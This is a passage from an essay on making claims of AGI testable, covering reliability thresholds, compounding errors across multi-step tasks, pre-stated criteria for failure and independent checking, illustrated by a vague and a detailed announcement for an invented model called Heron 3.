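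A definition of AGI can easily leave out reliability, which matters a great deal. Huxiu cites a measurement in which raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task an AI system could handle from 12 hours to 70 minutes. Errors also compound, so a machine that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An average success rate doesn't show which tasks will fail. If a machine always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks, an employer can give the rest to someone else, but if it might fail at any task one time in five, the employer has to check everything it does.

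Finally, the people making the claim should say which results would have counted against it, and ideally publish this before the test. They should also say who checked the claim, who paid for the checking and whether the checkers could publish a bad result. Brockman and Huang gave almost none of this in their announcements.

An invented company might announce its new model like this:

> Heron 3 is here, and it is AGI. It outperforms humans across a wide range of professional work.

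Nobody could show that this is false. If Heron failed at bookkeeping, the company could reply that the range was wide but did not include bookkeeping. A complete version would be longer and much duller:

> We use "AGI" to mean a system that does remote office work at least as well as experienced staff. We use this definition to decide when customers can run a system without supervision. Our claim covers Heron 3 as released on 4 May, with a web browser, its own written notes and no human help. A university laboratory wrote 400 new tasks, 20 from each of 20 office jobs. People with at least three years in the relevant job did the same tasks with the same tools and time limits, and succeeded at 88%. Heron tried each task ten times. It succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in all ten attempts on 74% of the tasks. In its weakest job it scored 79%, against 76% for the staff. We announced in March that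 we would not make this claim if Heron scored below the staff in any job, or made more than eight serious errors in the 4,000 attempts. It made six. We paid the laboratory in advance, and it was free to publish whatever it found.

A critic can now write new tasks for the same jobs and see whether the scores hold up, ask why eight serious errors should be acceptable in a system that nobody is supervising, or check whether customers are getting the version with the notes. She might also accept every number and still say that office work is too narrow to count as general intelligence. Further testing of Heron at office work would not answer that objection.
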